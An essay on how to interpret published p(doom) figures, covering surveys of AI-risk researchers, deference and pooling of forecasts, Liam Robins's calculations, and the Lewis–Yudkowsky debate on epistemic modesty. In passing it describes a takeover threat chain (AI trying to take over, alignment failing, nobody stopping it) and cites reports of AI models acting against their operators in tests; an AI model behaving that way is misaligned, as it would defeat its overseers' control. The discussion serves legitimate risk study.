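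How much it matters which number people give depends on how the result is used. In a 2022 survey of 738 people from two academic AI conferences, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. *If Anyone Builds It* cites this as evidence that such concerns are widespread in the field. Either kind of number supports that claim, since people who adopted a concern from others still have it. But anyone who treats the 48% as evidence of danger is assuming that most of those people looked at the question for themselves.

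Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, worded his questions more carefully than most when he surveyed people working on long-term AI risk in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people, and 44 replied. Both questions began "How likely do you think it is" and asked about the future being drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because of too little technical research on AI safety, and then because of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20% and 30%. Bensinger included three notes explaining what he meant, one of which described an imaginary world where ten thousand researchers had two centuries to work on safety before advanced AI arrived. He didn't specify in the notes whether respondents should take each other's views into account.

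One reader of the results suggested that future surveys ask for both independent impressions and all-things-considered credences, and predicted that the all-things-considered ones would be closer together. In an online discussion that prompted the survey, Bensinger had said he thought the risk was high. He warned that some respondents might have been following that discussion, and that this could have influenced their answers.

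A similar survey from 2020 came a little closer to asking for people's own views. Its organisers tried to restrict it to people who had "taken time to form their own views" about existential risk from AI, and 75 replied. But the organisers asked only for "your estimate" of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and people who have formed their own view can still report a different number after hearing from colleagues. The median was 10%. Respondents chose from a list that, as Bensinger pointed out, had fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have led them to think that low answers were normal. If so, respondents who lowered their answers for this reason were deferring to whoever wrote the list.

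The most recent of these surveys, from February 2026, covered people invited to a summit for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, 59 of whom let the organisers publish their answers. The question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Asking for "the probability" without mentioning the respondent might encourage people to give their best overall estimate. But several respondents commented on what disempowerment means, and it seems unlikely that they read much into the absence of "you".

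A critic complained that the survey results partly reflected memos by prominent people that the organisers had circulated. His complaint concerned the question of which risks deserve more money, but a memo could also influence a p(doom). One organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

We can't tell from the answers alone how much people deferred. In the 2026 survey, the middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%. Respondents may have been reporting what they think for themselves. But the same range would result if the middle half of their own views lay between about 7% and 75% and each respondent had then moved halfway, in log-odds, to a shared opinion of 25%. The median would be 25% in both cases.

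If they had deferred to people outside the group, even the median would be misleading. Suppose that each respondent had moved halfway towards Marta's five experts, who say 5%. A published median of 25% would then mean that the median of their own views was 68%:

0.5 × ln(0.68/0.32) + 0.5 × ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ ln(0.25/0.75)

Nobody knows whether the respondents did anything like this, and the example assumes they all deferred to the same extent. Because respondents weren't asked about deference, the published figures are equally consistent with a group whose own reasoning points to 25% and one whose own reasoning points to 68%.

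Differences between groups don't show which number people give either. In Bensinger's survey, the mean answer to the second question was 80% among respondents from MIRI and about 21% among those from OpenAI, so respondents hadn't all adopted a single view. People at MIRI might have deferred to their colleagues, but they might equally have joined because they already thought the risk was high, or been persuaded by arguments they heard at work.

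### Whom people defer to on AI timelines

One survey asked directly about deference, but on AI timelines rather than p(doom). In 2022 the researcher Sam Clarke argued that people who report timelines should say whom they are deferring to, to prevent double counting. In October of that year, at Kokotajlo's suggestion, he surveyed readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong, and 91 people answered. They named the three people they deferred to most on timelines, in order, and could name themselves.

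The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the timelines model. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next. The results hardly changed when Clarke and his co-author gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. They also grouped people whose views rest on similar assumptions or arguments, and put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together. A respondent who named all three had therefore consulted fewer than three independent opinions.

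Anyone who saw the announcement could take part, so the 91 participants may not be typical even of the two forums. They ranked their sources but didn't say how much weight each one had, so someone who ranked their own view first might have given it 90% of the weight or 40%. They also had to decide how closely they needed to examine an argument before counting it as their own, as Marta did with the expert's technical argument.

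The results may also overstate how much people rely on their own views. One commenter hadn't expected so many respondents to name themselves, and suspected that people with their own views were more eager to respond because it is "cool" to have them. Another proposed retitling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?" The first commenter also thought that some of the less popular names probably defer to the popular ones. If so, the respondents relied on Cotra and a few others even more than the counts suggest.

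Even with these problems, the survey is good evidence that deference on timelines was common among people who discuss AI risk, since the respondents probably leaned towards independent thinking and still named Cotra about as often as themselves. It is weaker evidence of deference on p(doom). Someone who borrows a date for human-level AI and then works out the chance of catastrophe from it, as Omar did, has borrowed a premise, so some of the deference must carry over, though it may not be much. In the 2026 summit survey, people who expected AI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines accounted for about 6% of the variation in p(doom). Nobody has asked people in the same way whose opinion they rely on for p(doom).

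So it is unclear what a typical p(doom) represents. The few people who label their figures are unusual in knowing the distinction, and they don't share a convention that could be applied to everyone else's. Hinton generally gives the public his lower, deferential number, 10 to 20%, which can be told apart from the other figures in the table only because he explained it at METR. The commenter on Ord's essay leans towards the non-deferential number, and the LessWrong essayist offers one that they don't believe. Most unlabelled figures are probably a mixture, because the people who give them have usually heard many others and weren't told to set them aside. There isn't enough evidence to say how much of each figure is the speaker's own, or even whether the usual p(doom) is higher or lower than the speaker's independent impression.

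## How can one person's two numbers differ tenfold?

Few people publish how they get from one number to the other. Liam Robins, who was studying mathematics at George Washington University in 2025, has done so twice. His figures have no special authority, since he says he lacks the technical knowledge to judge several of the steps, and he chose some of the probabilities by feel. But he wrote down nearly all of his reasoning, including the part he later decided was a mistake.

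In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, published on 12 June, Robins (2025) started from 30.63% and corrected it to 2.76%. By 23 June he had updated the post on his own blog, changing the two figures to 37.5% and 3.38%. In between, he had read an Anthropic paper about AI models that act against their operators in tests, and had lowered from 50% to 25% his estimate of the chance that the most powerful AI won't try to take over. He made the same corrections in both versions.

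### The chain behind 37.5%

Robins used a list of eleven claims that Liron Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, calls the Doom Train. Each claim is a reason to expect no catastrophe, and Robins gave most of them a probability. His stated probabilities reproduce his total if there are two routes to doom. On one route, AI escapes human control, which requires all of the following:

- Somebody builds AGI by 2040 (85%).
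- AI can go far beyond human intelligence (99%) and can threaten people physically (99%).
- Greater intelligence doesn't make it morally good (70%).
- It tries to take over (75%), and deliberate efforts to align it with human wishes fail (80%).
- Nobody stops it in time (80%), and it doesn't spare humanity (99%).

These probabilities multiply to 27.7%. In another 49.2% of cases, people have highly capable AI that can't or doesn't try to take over. Robins gave a 20% chance that this still ends badly, for instance because a dictator controls the AI. That adds 9.8 points, bringing the total to 37.5%. He wrote that the 20% estimate rested on "nothing but vibes", although it contributes about a quarter of the total.

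Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For example, someone who learns that alignment has failed may also become less hopeful that anybody will stop the AI in time. Shapira warned that the product of his probabilities is at best a rough approximation, because his claims don't divide the question neatly.

### From 37.5% to 3.38%

Robins thought 37.5% was far too high, and multiplied it by a number for each of three considerations:

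- **History (0.75).** People have often predicted the end of humanity, and they have always been wrong.
- **Superforecasters (0.2).** Forecasters selected for their outstanding records on short-range questions had put the risk at 0.12%.
- **Insiders (0.6).** AI developers and senior government officials might know things that the public doesn't, and they weren't behaving as if they expected to die.

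The three numbers multiply to 0.09, and 9% of 37.5% is 3.38%. His odds fell from 0.6 (0.375/0.625) to about 0.035 (0.0338/0.9662), a factor of about 17, compared with Marta's factor of six.

The 0.12% was a poor guide to what superforecasters in general believed, because it came from a group of sceptics. The 2023 study behind it, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, needed people who disagreed about the danger and brought together 22 of them. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

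Robins also made a mathematical error. He called his three multipliers Bayes factors, another name for likelihood ratios, which should multiply the odds, but he multiplied the probability. Multiplying his starting odds of 0.6 by the combined factor of 0.09 gives odds of 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%. The error matters more for people who start with a higher probability. As a reader of the post noticed, his method can never produce more than 9%, even for someone who starts at 100%. Applying the same factors to the odds would take someone from 99% to about 90%.

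Shapira, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, an interview from July 2025, explained that Bayes factors apply to odds. He also objected that Robins was treating his three considerations as independent, and that the two of them could probably think of others that pointed towards danger. Robins changed the factors during the conversation to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which raised his answer from 3% to 8%. (On the odds scale they would have given about 12%.)

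Before he wrote the post, Robins's gut feeling was between 1% and 5%, and his calculation landed in the middle of that range. He acknowledged that this looked suspicious, but told Shapira that he had already been thinking along these lines, so the same considerations had produced the gut feeling. That may well be true, but he may instead have settled on factors that brought 37.5% down to a number he already found believable, and the calculation would look the same in either case.

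The record of failed predictions is evidence about the world, like Marta's list of feared technologies, so using it isn't deference. Robins described his 38% (37.5% rounded up) as what he would say alone in a room, with no other people to consult and no "record of historical events". This excludes more than Aird's definition requires. If the history factor counts as part of Robins's own view, his independent impression in 2025 was about 28%, and deferring changed his number by a factor of about eight instead of eleven.

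### What Robins withdrew in 2026

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, published in August, Robins (2026) raised the first number to 42.22% and called the earlier corrections "completely wrong". He had become more confident that AGI would arrive by 2040. He also had less hope that intelligence brings moral goodness, because more capable systems had done things that they admitted were wrong. But he raised the chance that people would stop a rogue AI in time from 20% to 30%, because the incidents so far had been small enough to serve as warnings, and companies and governments had paid attention.

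He dropped the history factor for two reasons. First, most people who predicted the end of the world were religious zealots or cranks, whereas leading AI researchers are warning about their own field. The only similar case he could think of was nuclear weapons. Second, he argued that nobody can observe a past extinction of humanity, so we can learn nothing from its absence. He had half conceded this to Shapira a year earlier, when Shapira pointed out that people would have seen no extinction up to 2027 whether or not humanity was going to die out that year. This argument is sound for extinction, but it doesn't cover predictions of famines or wars that would have left survivors, and someone who thinks that experts tend to exaggerate dangers in general could still learn from those.

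Robins dropped the insider factor because he now considered it naive. Developers may press on despite believing that AI could kill everyone, because they think the benefits are worth the risk or because they can't stop while their competitors continue. Officials may overlook the danger or be afraid to mention it. If so, their calm is little evidence of safety. He added that insiders were no longer calm, and cited a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for government help in pacing progress. He didn't raise his estimate in response to these warnings. That is consistent if he thinks insiders' public behaviour is uninformative, but someone who had been reassured by their silence should be alarmed by the change.

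He still included the superforecasters, giving 60% of the weight to their new median of 0.88% and 40% to his own 42.22%. This produced his 17.42%. He described the 60% as a reduction from the 80% he had given them in 2025, but that year he had multiplied his own estimate by 0.2, which is the same as giving 80% of the weight to a forecast of zero.

Almost all of the rise from 3.38% to 17.42% came from the new method. If Robins had multiplied his new 42.22% by the old 0.09, he would have reported 3.8%. A reader who saw only the two headline figures would think he had become five times as worried about AI in a year, when the estimate from his own reasoning had changed by less than five percentage points.

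### Two ways of pooling

Robins's 2026 calculation is an example of linear pooling, which averages probabilities. If r is his own probability, s is the superforecasters' and w is the weight he gives them, the pooled probability p is

p = w × s + (1 − w) × r

With his numbers, that is 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Logarithmic pooling averages the log-odds instead:

ln(p/(1−p)) = w × ln(s/(1−s)) + (1 − w) × ln(r/(1−r))

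The log-odds of 0.88% are −4.72 and those of 42.22% are −0.31. Weighting them 60 to 40 gives −2.96, or a probability of about 4.9%, which is less than a third of the headline figure Robins published. He could have published this lower figure without changing his mind about AI or the superforecasters. He mentioned that he could have adjusted his probability logarithmically, and described both the rule and the weight as largely arbitrary.

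| Weight on the superforecasters | Linear pooling | Logarithmic pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34.0% | 23.2% |
| 40% | 25.7% | 11.1% |
| 60% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| 64% | 15.8% | 4.2% |
| 80% | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| 92% | 4.2% | 1.2% |

For his two numbers to differ tenfold, the pooled one would have to be about 4.2%. The weight this requires under the linear rule is

(42.22 − 4.22) / (42.22 − 0.88) = 0.92

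The log-odds of 4.22% are −3.12, so under the logarithmic rule it is

(3.12 − 0.31) / (4.72 − 0.31) = 0.64

A person who pools linearly must therefore defer almost completely to get a tenfold gap. Even if the superforecasters had said zero, the person would have to give them 90% of the weight, because the result always includes the person's own estimate multiplied by its weight. Robins's 2025 corrections were equivalent to putting 91% of the weight on zero, which gave him an elevenfold gap. With logarithmic pooling, a person can get a tenfold gap while giving their own view more than a third of the weight.

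Not everyone who defers ends up with so large a gap. Hinton's two numbers differ by only about 2.5 to 5 times.

### When each rule makes sense

Linear pooling suits someone who thinks that one of two analyses is right but doesn't know which. Suppose Robins believes there is a 60% chance that the superforecasters have understood the question and a 40% chance that he has. The risk is 0.88% if they are right and 42.22% if he is. His probability of doom is then 17.42% by the ordinary rules of probability. Marta did the same when she gave her model and her list of technologies a 50% chance each of being right.

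But those weights can't stay fixed as evidence comes in. Suppose a new incident is four times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. If Robins updates his pooled 17.42% on this incident, he gets 45.8%. If he and the superforecasters each update first and he then pools their answers 60 to 40, he gets 31.9%. The two results differ because the incident was more likely on his analysis than on theirs, so he should now give his own more weight. Once he adjusts the weights, both methods give 45.8%. Logarithmic pooling gives the same answer in either order without any adjustment.

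Logarithmic pooling suits someone who sees the two numbers as imperfect estimates of the same quantity. If each side's log-odds equal those of a perfect reasoner with both sides' evidence, plus a random error, then averaging the log-odds is a sensible way to cancel some of the error, with more weight for whichever side tends to make smaller errors. But very small probabilities have a great deal of influence on the result. If the superforecasters had said 0.088% instead of 0.88%, the linear result would have moved only from 17.4% to 16.9%, while the logarithmic result would have dropped from 4.9% to 1.3%. That sensitivity is reasonable if forecasters can tell one chance in a hundred from one in a thousand, but much less so if both figures just mean "very unlikely" to them.

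Neither rule follows from Bayes' theorem. To use the theorem, Robins would need to know how likely the superforecasters were to say 0.88% if AI will cause a catastrophe, and how likely they were to say it if AI won't. His linear result implies that they were about 3.5 times as likely to say it if AI won't cause a catastrophe, and his logarithmic result implies about 14 times. He didn't estimate either ratio. He wrote that the theorem alone is "underspecified" here, and instead relied on how much he trusted the superforecasters compared with himself.

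The missing ingredient is a model of how their opinion relates to the truth, and different models give wildly different answers. Suppose Robins and the superforecasters started from the same credence and then each found separate evidence. Bayes' theorem then says to multiply their odds together and divide by the odds they started from:

- If they both started at 50%, the combined probability is 0.6%. The superforecasters must have found very strong evidence of safety to get down to 0.88%.
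- If they both started at 10%, it is 5.5%.
- If they both started at 1%, it is 39%. The superforecasters have hardly moved, so they can't have found much, while Robins has found strong evidence of danger.

If the superforecasters already know everything that Robins knows and have weighed it properly, he should adopt their 0.88%. He wrote that he should defer almost completely if they were perfectly calibrated, meaning that things they call 10% likely happen 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But good calibration isn't enough to justify that, because a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day can be perfectly calibrated, and someone who has looked out of the window can still do better. How far Robins should defer depends on whether he has noticed anything that the superforecasters haven't taken into account.

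He chose 60% partly because he suspects that they underestimate AI. Their record on near-term questions also doesn't show that they are more accurate than specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 such questions.

### What the 0.88% measures

The superforecasters answered a different question from Robins. Their 0.88% comes from a survey held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The text of that summary gives medians for experts but not for superforecasters, so I rely on Robins for the superforecasters' figures of 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. These are of the same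 order as the experts' medians of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

Robins noted that killing a tenth of humanity is a weaker condition than extinction, but he pooled the numbers without adjusting for the difference. If by doom he means extinction, the superforecasters' figure should probably be lower than 0.88%, perhaps much lower. That would hardly change his linear result but could greatly reduce a logarithmic one. He may instead mean something broader, because his chain includes futures where AI does what its owners want and the outcome is still bad. One of these could be a permanent dictatorship that doesn't kill a tenth of the population. The superforecasters' question leaves out such futures, so 0.88% could also be too low.

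The dates don't match exactly either. Robins's chain sets a deadline of 2040 for AGI but none for the catastrophe that follows. He compared it with the superforecasters' figure for 2050. If he had used their 2.4% for 2100, linear pooling would have given 18.3% and logarithmic pooling 8.7%.

Part of the gap between 42.22% and 0.88% may come from different expectations about the speed of AI progress, since Robins is confident that AGI will arrive by 2040. Among the experts in the same survey, the median probability of a catastrophe by 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 5% if it progresses rapidly. The superforecasters' estimate for rapid progress would fit Robins's expectations better than their overall median does. By using the overall median, he deferred to them on both how fast AI will advance and how dangerous it is.

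## How far should a person move towards other people's views on AI risk?

Robins gave the superforecasters 60% of the weight and described that figure as largely arbitrary. Gregory Lewis would probably have told him to give them more. In autumn 2017, Lewis published *In defence of epistemic modesty*, where he argues that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of anyone equally reliable. That same autumn, Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book that argues against such modesty.

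### Lewis's argument

Lewis imagines two equally good judges, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They have told each other all their reasons, but Adam still puts the probability at 80% and Beatrice puts it at 40%. Oliver, a bystander who knows nothing about trees, has no reason to favour either of them, so he should say 60%. Adam knows everything Oliver knows about how reliable he and Beatrice are. Lewis concludes that Adam should say 60% too, because the fact that one of the opinions is his own is not evidence about the tree.

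Adam has looked at the leaves and Oliver hasn't, but Lewis argues that Adam's 80% already includes what he made of them. If Adam moves to 60% and then edges back up because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he counts the same evidence twice.

The argument so far assumes that the two people are equally reliable. Lewis thinks that on most serious questions, some group has studied the subject for years and is more reliable than the reader. He compares the reader's brain to a sundial and the experts' brains to an atomic clock, because someone who can see the clock learns almost nothing more from the sundial. A few months of careful reading doesn't change this, so he would probably tell Marta, who has spent months reading about AI risk, to adopt the five experts' 5%.

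Lewis also relies on errors cancelling out. If people's guesses scatter randomly around the truth, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so it is about three times smaller for ten people and ten times smaller for a hundred. Errors cancel only to the extent that people make different mistakes. If half of the variance in everyone's errors comes from a shared source, averaging a hundred people's guesses reduces the typical error by only about 29%.

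Averaging two people's probabilities isn't always right, as Lewis acknowledges in a footnote with an example from Hal Finney. Someone flips two coins out of sight, and both land heads. You learn the result of one and I learn the result of the other, so each of us puts the probability of two heads at 1/2. Once we hear each other's answer, we should both say 1, because anyone who had seen tails would have said 0. Similarly, if two people start out thinking AI risk is low and find separate evidence of danger, their combined evidence can justify a higher probability than either reached alone.

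If Marta thinks she has noticed something the experts have missed, Lewis suggests that she predict what credence they would have after hearing her argument, and adopt it herself. Better still, she can show them the argument. If they have heard it before and still say 5%, she has learnt that it is weaker than she thought. The same applies to reassuring arguments. Someone who dismisses the danger because people could just switch the machine off should assume that the people who worry about it have already considered this.

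### Yudkowsky on when experts fail

Yudkowsky's main example, from *Inadequacy and modesty*, the first chapter of his book, is his conclusion that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and holding back the country's economy. When a friend asked how someone who wasn't an economist could know this, he compared the bank with the stock market. He accepts the market's prices for large companies without question, because anyone who finds an error can make a fortune by trading on it, and their trades correct the price. Nobody could make money by correcting the Bank of Japan, and its governors earned no bonus when the economy did well, so a bad policy could last for years. When the bank changed course under new leadership, the economy, which had been shrinking, grew by 2.3%.

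This is weak evidence, since an economy can grow for many reasons and Yudkowsky admits that he cherry-picked the case. But it is useful to check, as he does, whether anybody gains by being right and whether they find out when they are wrong. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe do badly on both counts, because nobody can collect winnings for correctly predicting extinction, and someone who predicts it wrongly may not find out for decades. So no group's opinion on p(doom) deserves as much trust as Yudkowsky gives to share prices.

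Lewis answered arguments of this kind by asking "How are you better?" Marta gets no more feedback about extinction than the experts do. She may distrust people at AI companies because their salaries depend on AI, but another group without that problem may still know more than she does. She could turn to academic researchers, for example, although some of them also receive money from the companies.

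In *Living in an inadequate world*, a later chapter, Yudkowsky argues that a person can do better than an official body without being better at its subject. He judged Japan's monetary policy by reading economists who disagreed with one another and deciding to trust critics such as Scott Sumner, rather than working it out himself. He compares this to picking which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race, which is far easier than winning it. Experts on AI risk already disagree, so Marta would also be choosing among existing opinions. Lewis would ask why her choice should count for anything, since a bystander who knew the experts were split would hardly change his mind on hearing which side a software engineer favoured.

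Yudkowsky doesn't think that people should habitually distrust experts. He warns that anyone who goes looking for incompetence will find it everywhere, and that many people who try to pick out brave dissenters end up trusting faith healers. When his girlfriend developed a headache and began to see lopsided blobs of colour, he feared a stroke and couldn't understand why nobody in the emergency room seemed concerned. She was having a migraine, and he thinks the nurses knew it. Their calm was good evidence because they had seen many migraines, whereas the calm faces in Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room were worthless as evidence because nobody there knew anything about the smoke. Before Marta takes comfort from her five experts, she needs to find out whether they are more like the nurses or the people in that room.

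Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky argues against judging oneself only as a member of some very broad group. Suppose people are dreaming in a third of the moments when they believe they are awake. Someone who considered only that figure would have to put the chance that they are dreaming now at one third, and ignore everything that makes being awake different from dreaming. Robins made a similar mistake in 2025 with the history factor he later dropped.

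Lewis's version of modesty is less open to this objection because he allows people to weigh groups by how reliable they are. Yudkowsky thinks that a consistently modest person would have to believe in God because most of humanity does. Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 10%. He gives little weight to the majority because most believers didn't reach their belief independently, and more to well-informed people, who tend to be atheists. To reach that figure, he had to judge who was well informed and whose opinions were independent. He concedes that in hard cases, making these judgments starts to resemble the direct reasoning that modesty was supposed to replace.

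### The argument over track records

If Lewis and Yudkowsky both allow some judgement about whom to trust, they differ mainly over how often that judgement should overrule a consensus. In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis divides Yudkowsky's position into two claims: that expert groups often do worse than a sensible outsider would, and that outsiders can reliably tell when. Betting against experts makes sense only if both claims are true. Lewis thought the best evidence for them would be a good record of such bets, and he didn't see one.

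Lewis found only two successes in Yudkowsky's book and considered both weak. One was the Bank of Japan, where Yudkowsky took the argument from a recognised economist. The other was a medical treatment tried on only one person. Lewis weighed these against Yudkowsky's admission that he had made a bad mistake in endorsing Gary Taubes's theories about the causes of obesity. Lewis's general impression is that people with a reputation for contrarian insight beat chance but are still wrong more often than not. He compares them to venture capitalists, who can do well even if most of their investments fail. Disagreement from such contrarians should make other people somewhat less confident in a consensus, but shouldn't make them abandon it.

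Another participant thought that Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong track record, and counted it as evidence against modesty. Both sides had only hand-picked predictions to go on, so the exchange didn't settle much.

Lewis credited Yudkowsky's community with "one big win (re. AI)". This matters a great deal because Marta has to decide whom to trust about AI. If skill at forecasting is specific to a subject, a success on AI counts for more than failures on diet. But the success was taking the danger seriously years before most scientists did. That is good evidence that Yudkowsky could spot an important question, but much weaker evidence about whether the probability of catastrophe is 5% or 95%, since someone who believed either figure could have given the same early warning. His record on AI also includes mistakes. He writes that he lost money to his friend, who bet that AI would improve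 faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected.

### What philosophers add

Philosophers had been debating similar cases for some years. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga defended the equal weight view. Roughly, when you and an adviser disagree about a question, you should think you are only as likely to be right as you would have thought before either of you worked on it. If you would have expected to be right in half of such disagreements, you should give the two answers equal weight.

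Elga's view requires less deference to opponents than it seems to. He thought that in disputes over subjects such as abortion, each side also disagrees with the other about many related questions, so neither has any reason to regard the other as equally reliable. The same is true of AI risk. A person who expects a catastrophe probably also disagrees with the sceptics about how fast AI will improve and whether AI systems will pursue their own goals. This reasoning makes it very easy to dismiss opponents, because you can discount anyone who disagrees with you about enough related questions. A record of resolved predictions is a fairer test of reliability, since neither side decides which predictions were right.

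Thomas Kelly objected to equal weight in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). Suppose that what Adam and Beatrice know about the tree supports 40%, and that Adam has made a mistake. If both move to 60%, Beatrice's good reasoning makes no difference to the outcome. Kelly thinks that what they should believe depends on the original evidence as well as on the two opinions, so both should end up below 60%. This seems right for ideal reasoners. But Adam feels as sure of his reasoning as Beatrice does of hers, so neither can use Kelly's view to work out who should move further. The view does give them a reason to keep comparing arguments before they compromise.

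Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, defends modesty on broader grounds than disagreement, since people can also learn in other ways that their thinking is unreliable. In an example from Elga, you do a calculation in a sealed chamber and then learn that there was too little oxygen for you to think clearly. You should now doubt your answer even if nobody has disputed it. Christensen thinks philosophers should similarly doubt their own theories, given how rarely philosophers agree. He describes a student who is 95% confident of one answer to a puzzle about rational choice. After finding that a little over 70% of specialists agree with her and over 20% prefer the other answer, she lowers her confidence to 75%.

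Many philosophers reject modesty, so a modest person should doubt modesty too. Lewis admits that most of the people he would defer to on the subject disagree with him, and his incomplete solution is to make an exception for modesty itself. Elga proposed a similar exception in 2010. Christensen finds it hard to justify, because the reasons for doubting one's other philosophical opinions apply equally to this one. He argues that a person can rationally lose confidence in modesty as a theory and still form beliefs in the way it recommends. Some philosophers have defended this combination by saying that such a person expects modest beliefs to be more accurate. Christensen thinks that defence fails but isn't needed. If he is right, Marta can let the experts' opinion affect hers without first settling the philosophical debate.

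Modesty can raise a person's estimate of AI risk as well as lower it. If people reason badly about the future of AI, someone who is 95% sure of catastrophe should be less sure. But a forecaster who puts extinction at 0.38% is more than 99% sure that it won't happen, and is reasoning about the same difficult subject. It would make little sense for both to move to 50%, since extinction is one very specific outcome among many. They need some other number to move towards, and people disagree about what it should be.

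### Whom to defer to on AI risk

Lewis suggests finding the group best placed to answer a question and believing what it believes. If its members disagree, he recommends having little confidence in any answer. He knows that the right group can be hard to identify. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have called a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones impossible, while Manhattan Project physicists would have disagreed. An outsider would have had to decide whether this was a question about explosives or about physics. On AI risk, Marta could turn to superforecasters, who have shown skill at prediction, or to AI researchers, who know the technology, or to people who work on AI safety, who have spent the most time on this danger.

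The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put two of these groups together. From June to October, 169 forecasters, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts, went through four stages in which they discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them. The organisers offered prizes for well-argued explanations. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, give these final medians for AI:

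| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

"Extinction" here includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, and both groups thought it much less likely than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Some teams argued for low estimates of extinction risk by pointing out that millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. This argument is a much weaker reason to doubt that people could permanently lose control of their future, which many people include in their p(doom).

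The case for superforecasters is that they have made accurate predictions on hundreds of questions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods, and may be less prone to groupthink than specialists. Hadshar and the institute point out that there is little evidence that this skill extends to technical subjects like AI, to distant dates or to unprecedented events. The evidence that exists on AI is unfavourable. Superforecasters in the tournament put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. A single surprise could be bad luck, and people tend to quote the forecasts that went wrong, but this one was about the speed of AI progress, which is directly relevant to the risk.

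If superforecasters expect AI to improve too slowly, a reader can adjust their estimate of extinction using a question the organisers asked after the tournament, which told participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. So a reader who thinks AGI is coming soon could raise the superforecasters' estimate to about 1%, or somewhat more if AGI is coming long before 2070. This is still far below Marta's 40%. The assumption shrinks the gap between the two groups' medians by only about a sixth in log-odds, so they mainly disagree about what AGI would do.

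The institute's 2026 figures, some of which Robins reported, can be roughly compared with those from the tournament four years earlier. The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 went from 0.73% to 0.88%, a small change given how quickly AI advanced in that time. Their figure for 2030 rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. The experts' median for 2050 was 5% in the tournament and 2% in 2026. The gap between the groups therefore narrowed from about sevenfold to about twofold, mostly because the experts' number was lower. The two surveys drew on different panels, so the lower number doesn't show that the experts changed their minds.

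Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, so the tournament's organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. In both groups, people who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the fifth of superforecasters who did it best, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. This result may not favour the sceptics, though, because superforecasters beat the experts at this task only by being better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may just have known what their friends thought.

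AI experts know more about the systems, but they were no more accurate than the superforecasters on the tournament's near-term questions. The people who worry most about AI may also have chosen the field because they were already worried. Lewis discusses a similar case in philosophy. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion are theists. The arguments for God may be better than other philosophers realise, or believers may be keener to study them.

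To see how strong this effect could be, suppose that half of the people who study the arguments about AI carefully conclude that the risk is 2%, and the other half conclude that it is 30%. If the second group is nine times as likely to make a career of AI safety, 90% of the people in the field will say 30%, although only half of those who studied the arguments reached that view. To correct for this, Marta would need to know how many people studied the arguments and then went into other work, which nobody records. She can at least ask people in the field what they believed when they joined and what has changed their minds since. At AI companies the selection may run the other way, since people who expect AI to kill everyone have a good reason not to help build it.

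Which group Marta chooses affects her answer more than how far she moves towards it. The table shows the results if she starts at 40% and moves part of the way, in log-odds, towards each of three medians for this century. The third median comes from the February 2026 survey of people invited to an AI safety summit.

| Group she defers to | Its median | Halfway | Four fifths of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
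| Superforecasters in the tournament | 0.38% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | 12.6% | 5.4% |
| People invited to the summit | 25% | 32.0% | 27.7% |

The comparison is imperfect because the summit survey also counted permanent disempowerment. If Marta gives the two tournament groups equal weight and ignores her own view, she gets between 1% and 2%, depending on how she pools them. If she adds the summit group, she gets between 3% and 9%. Lewis's rule doesn't specify which groups to include, so two people could follow it and get estimates that differ several-fold.

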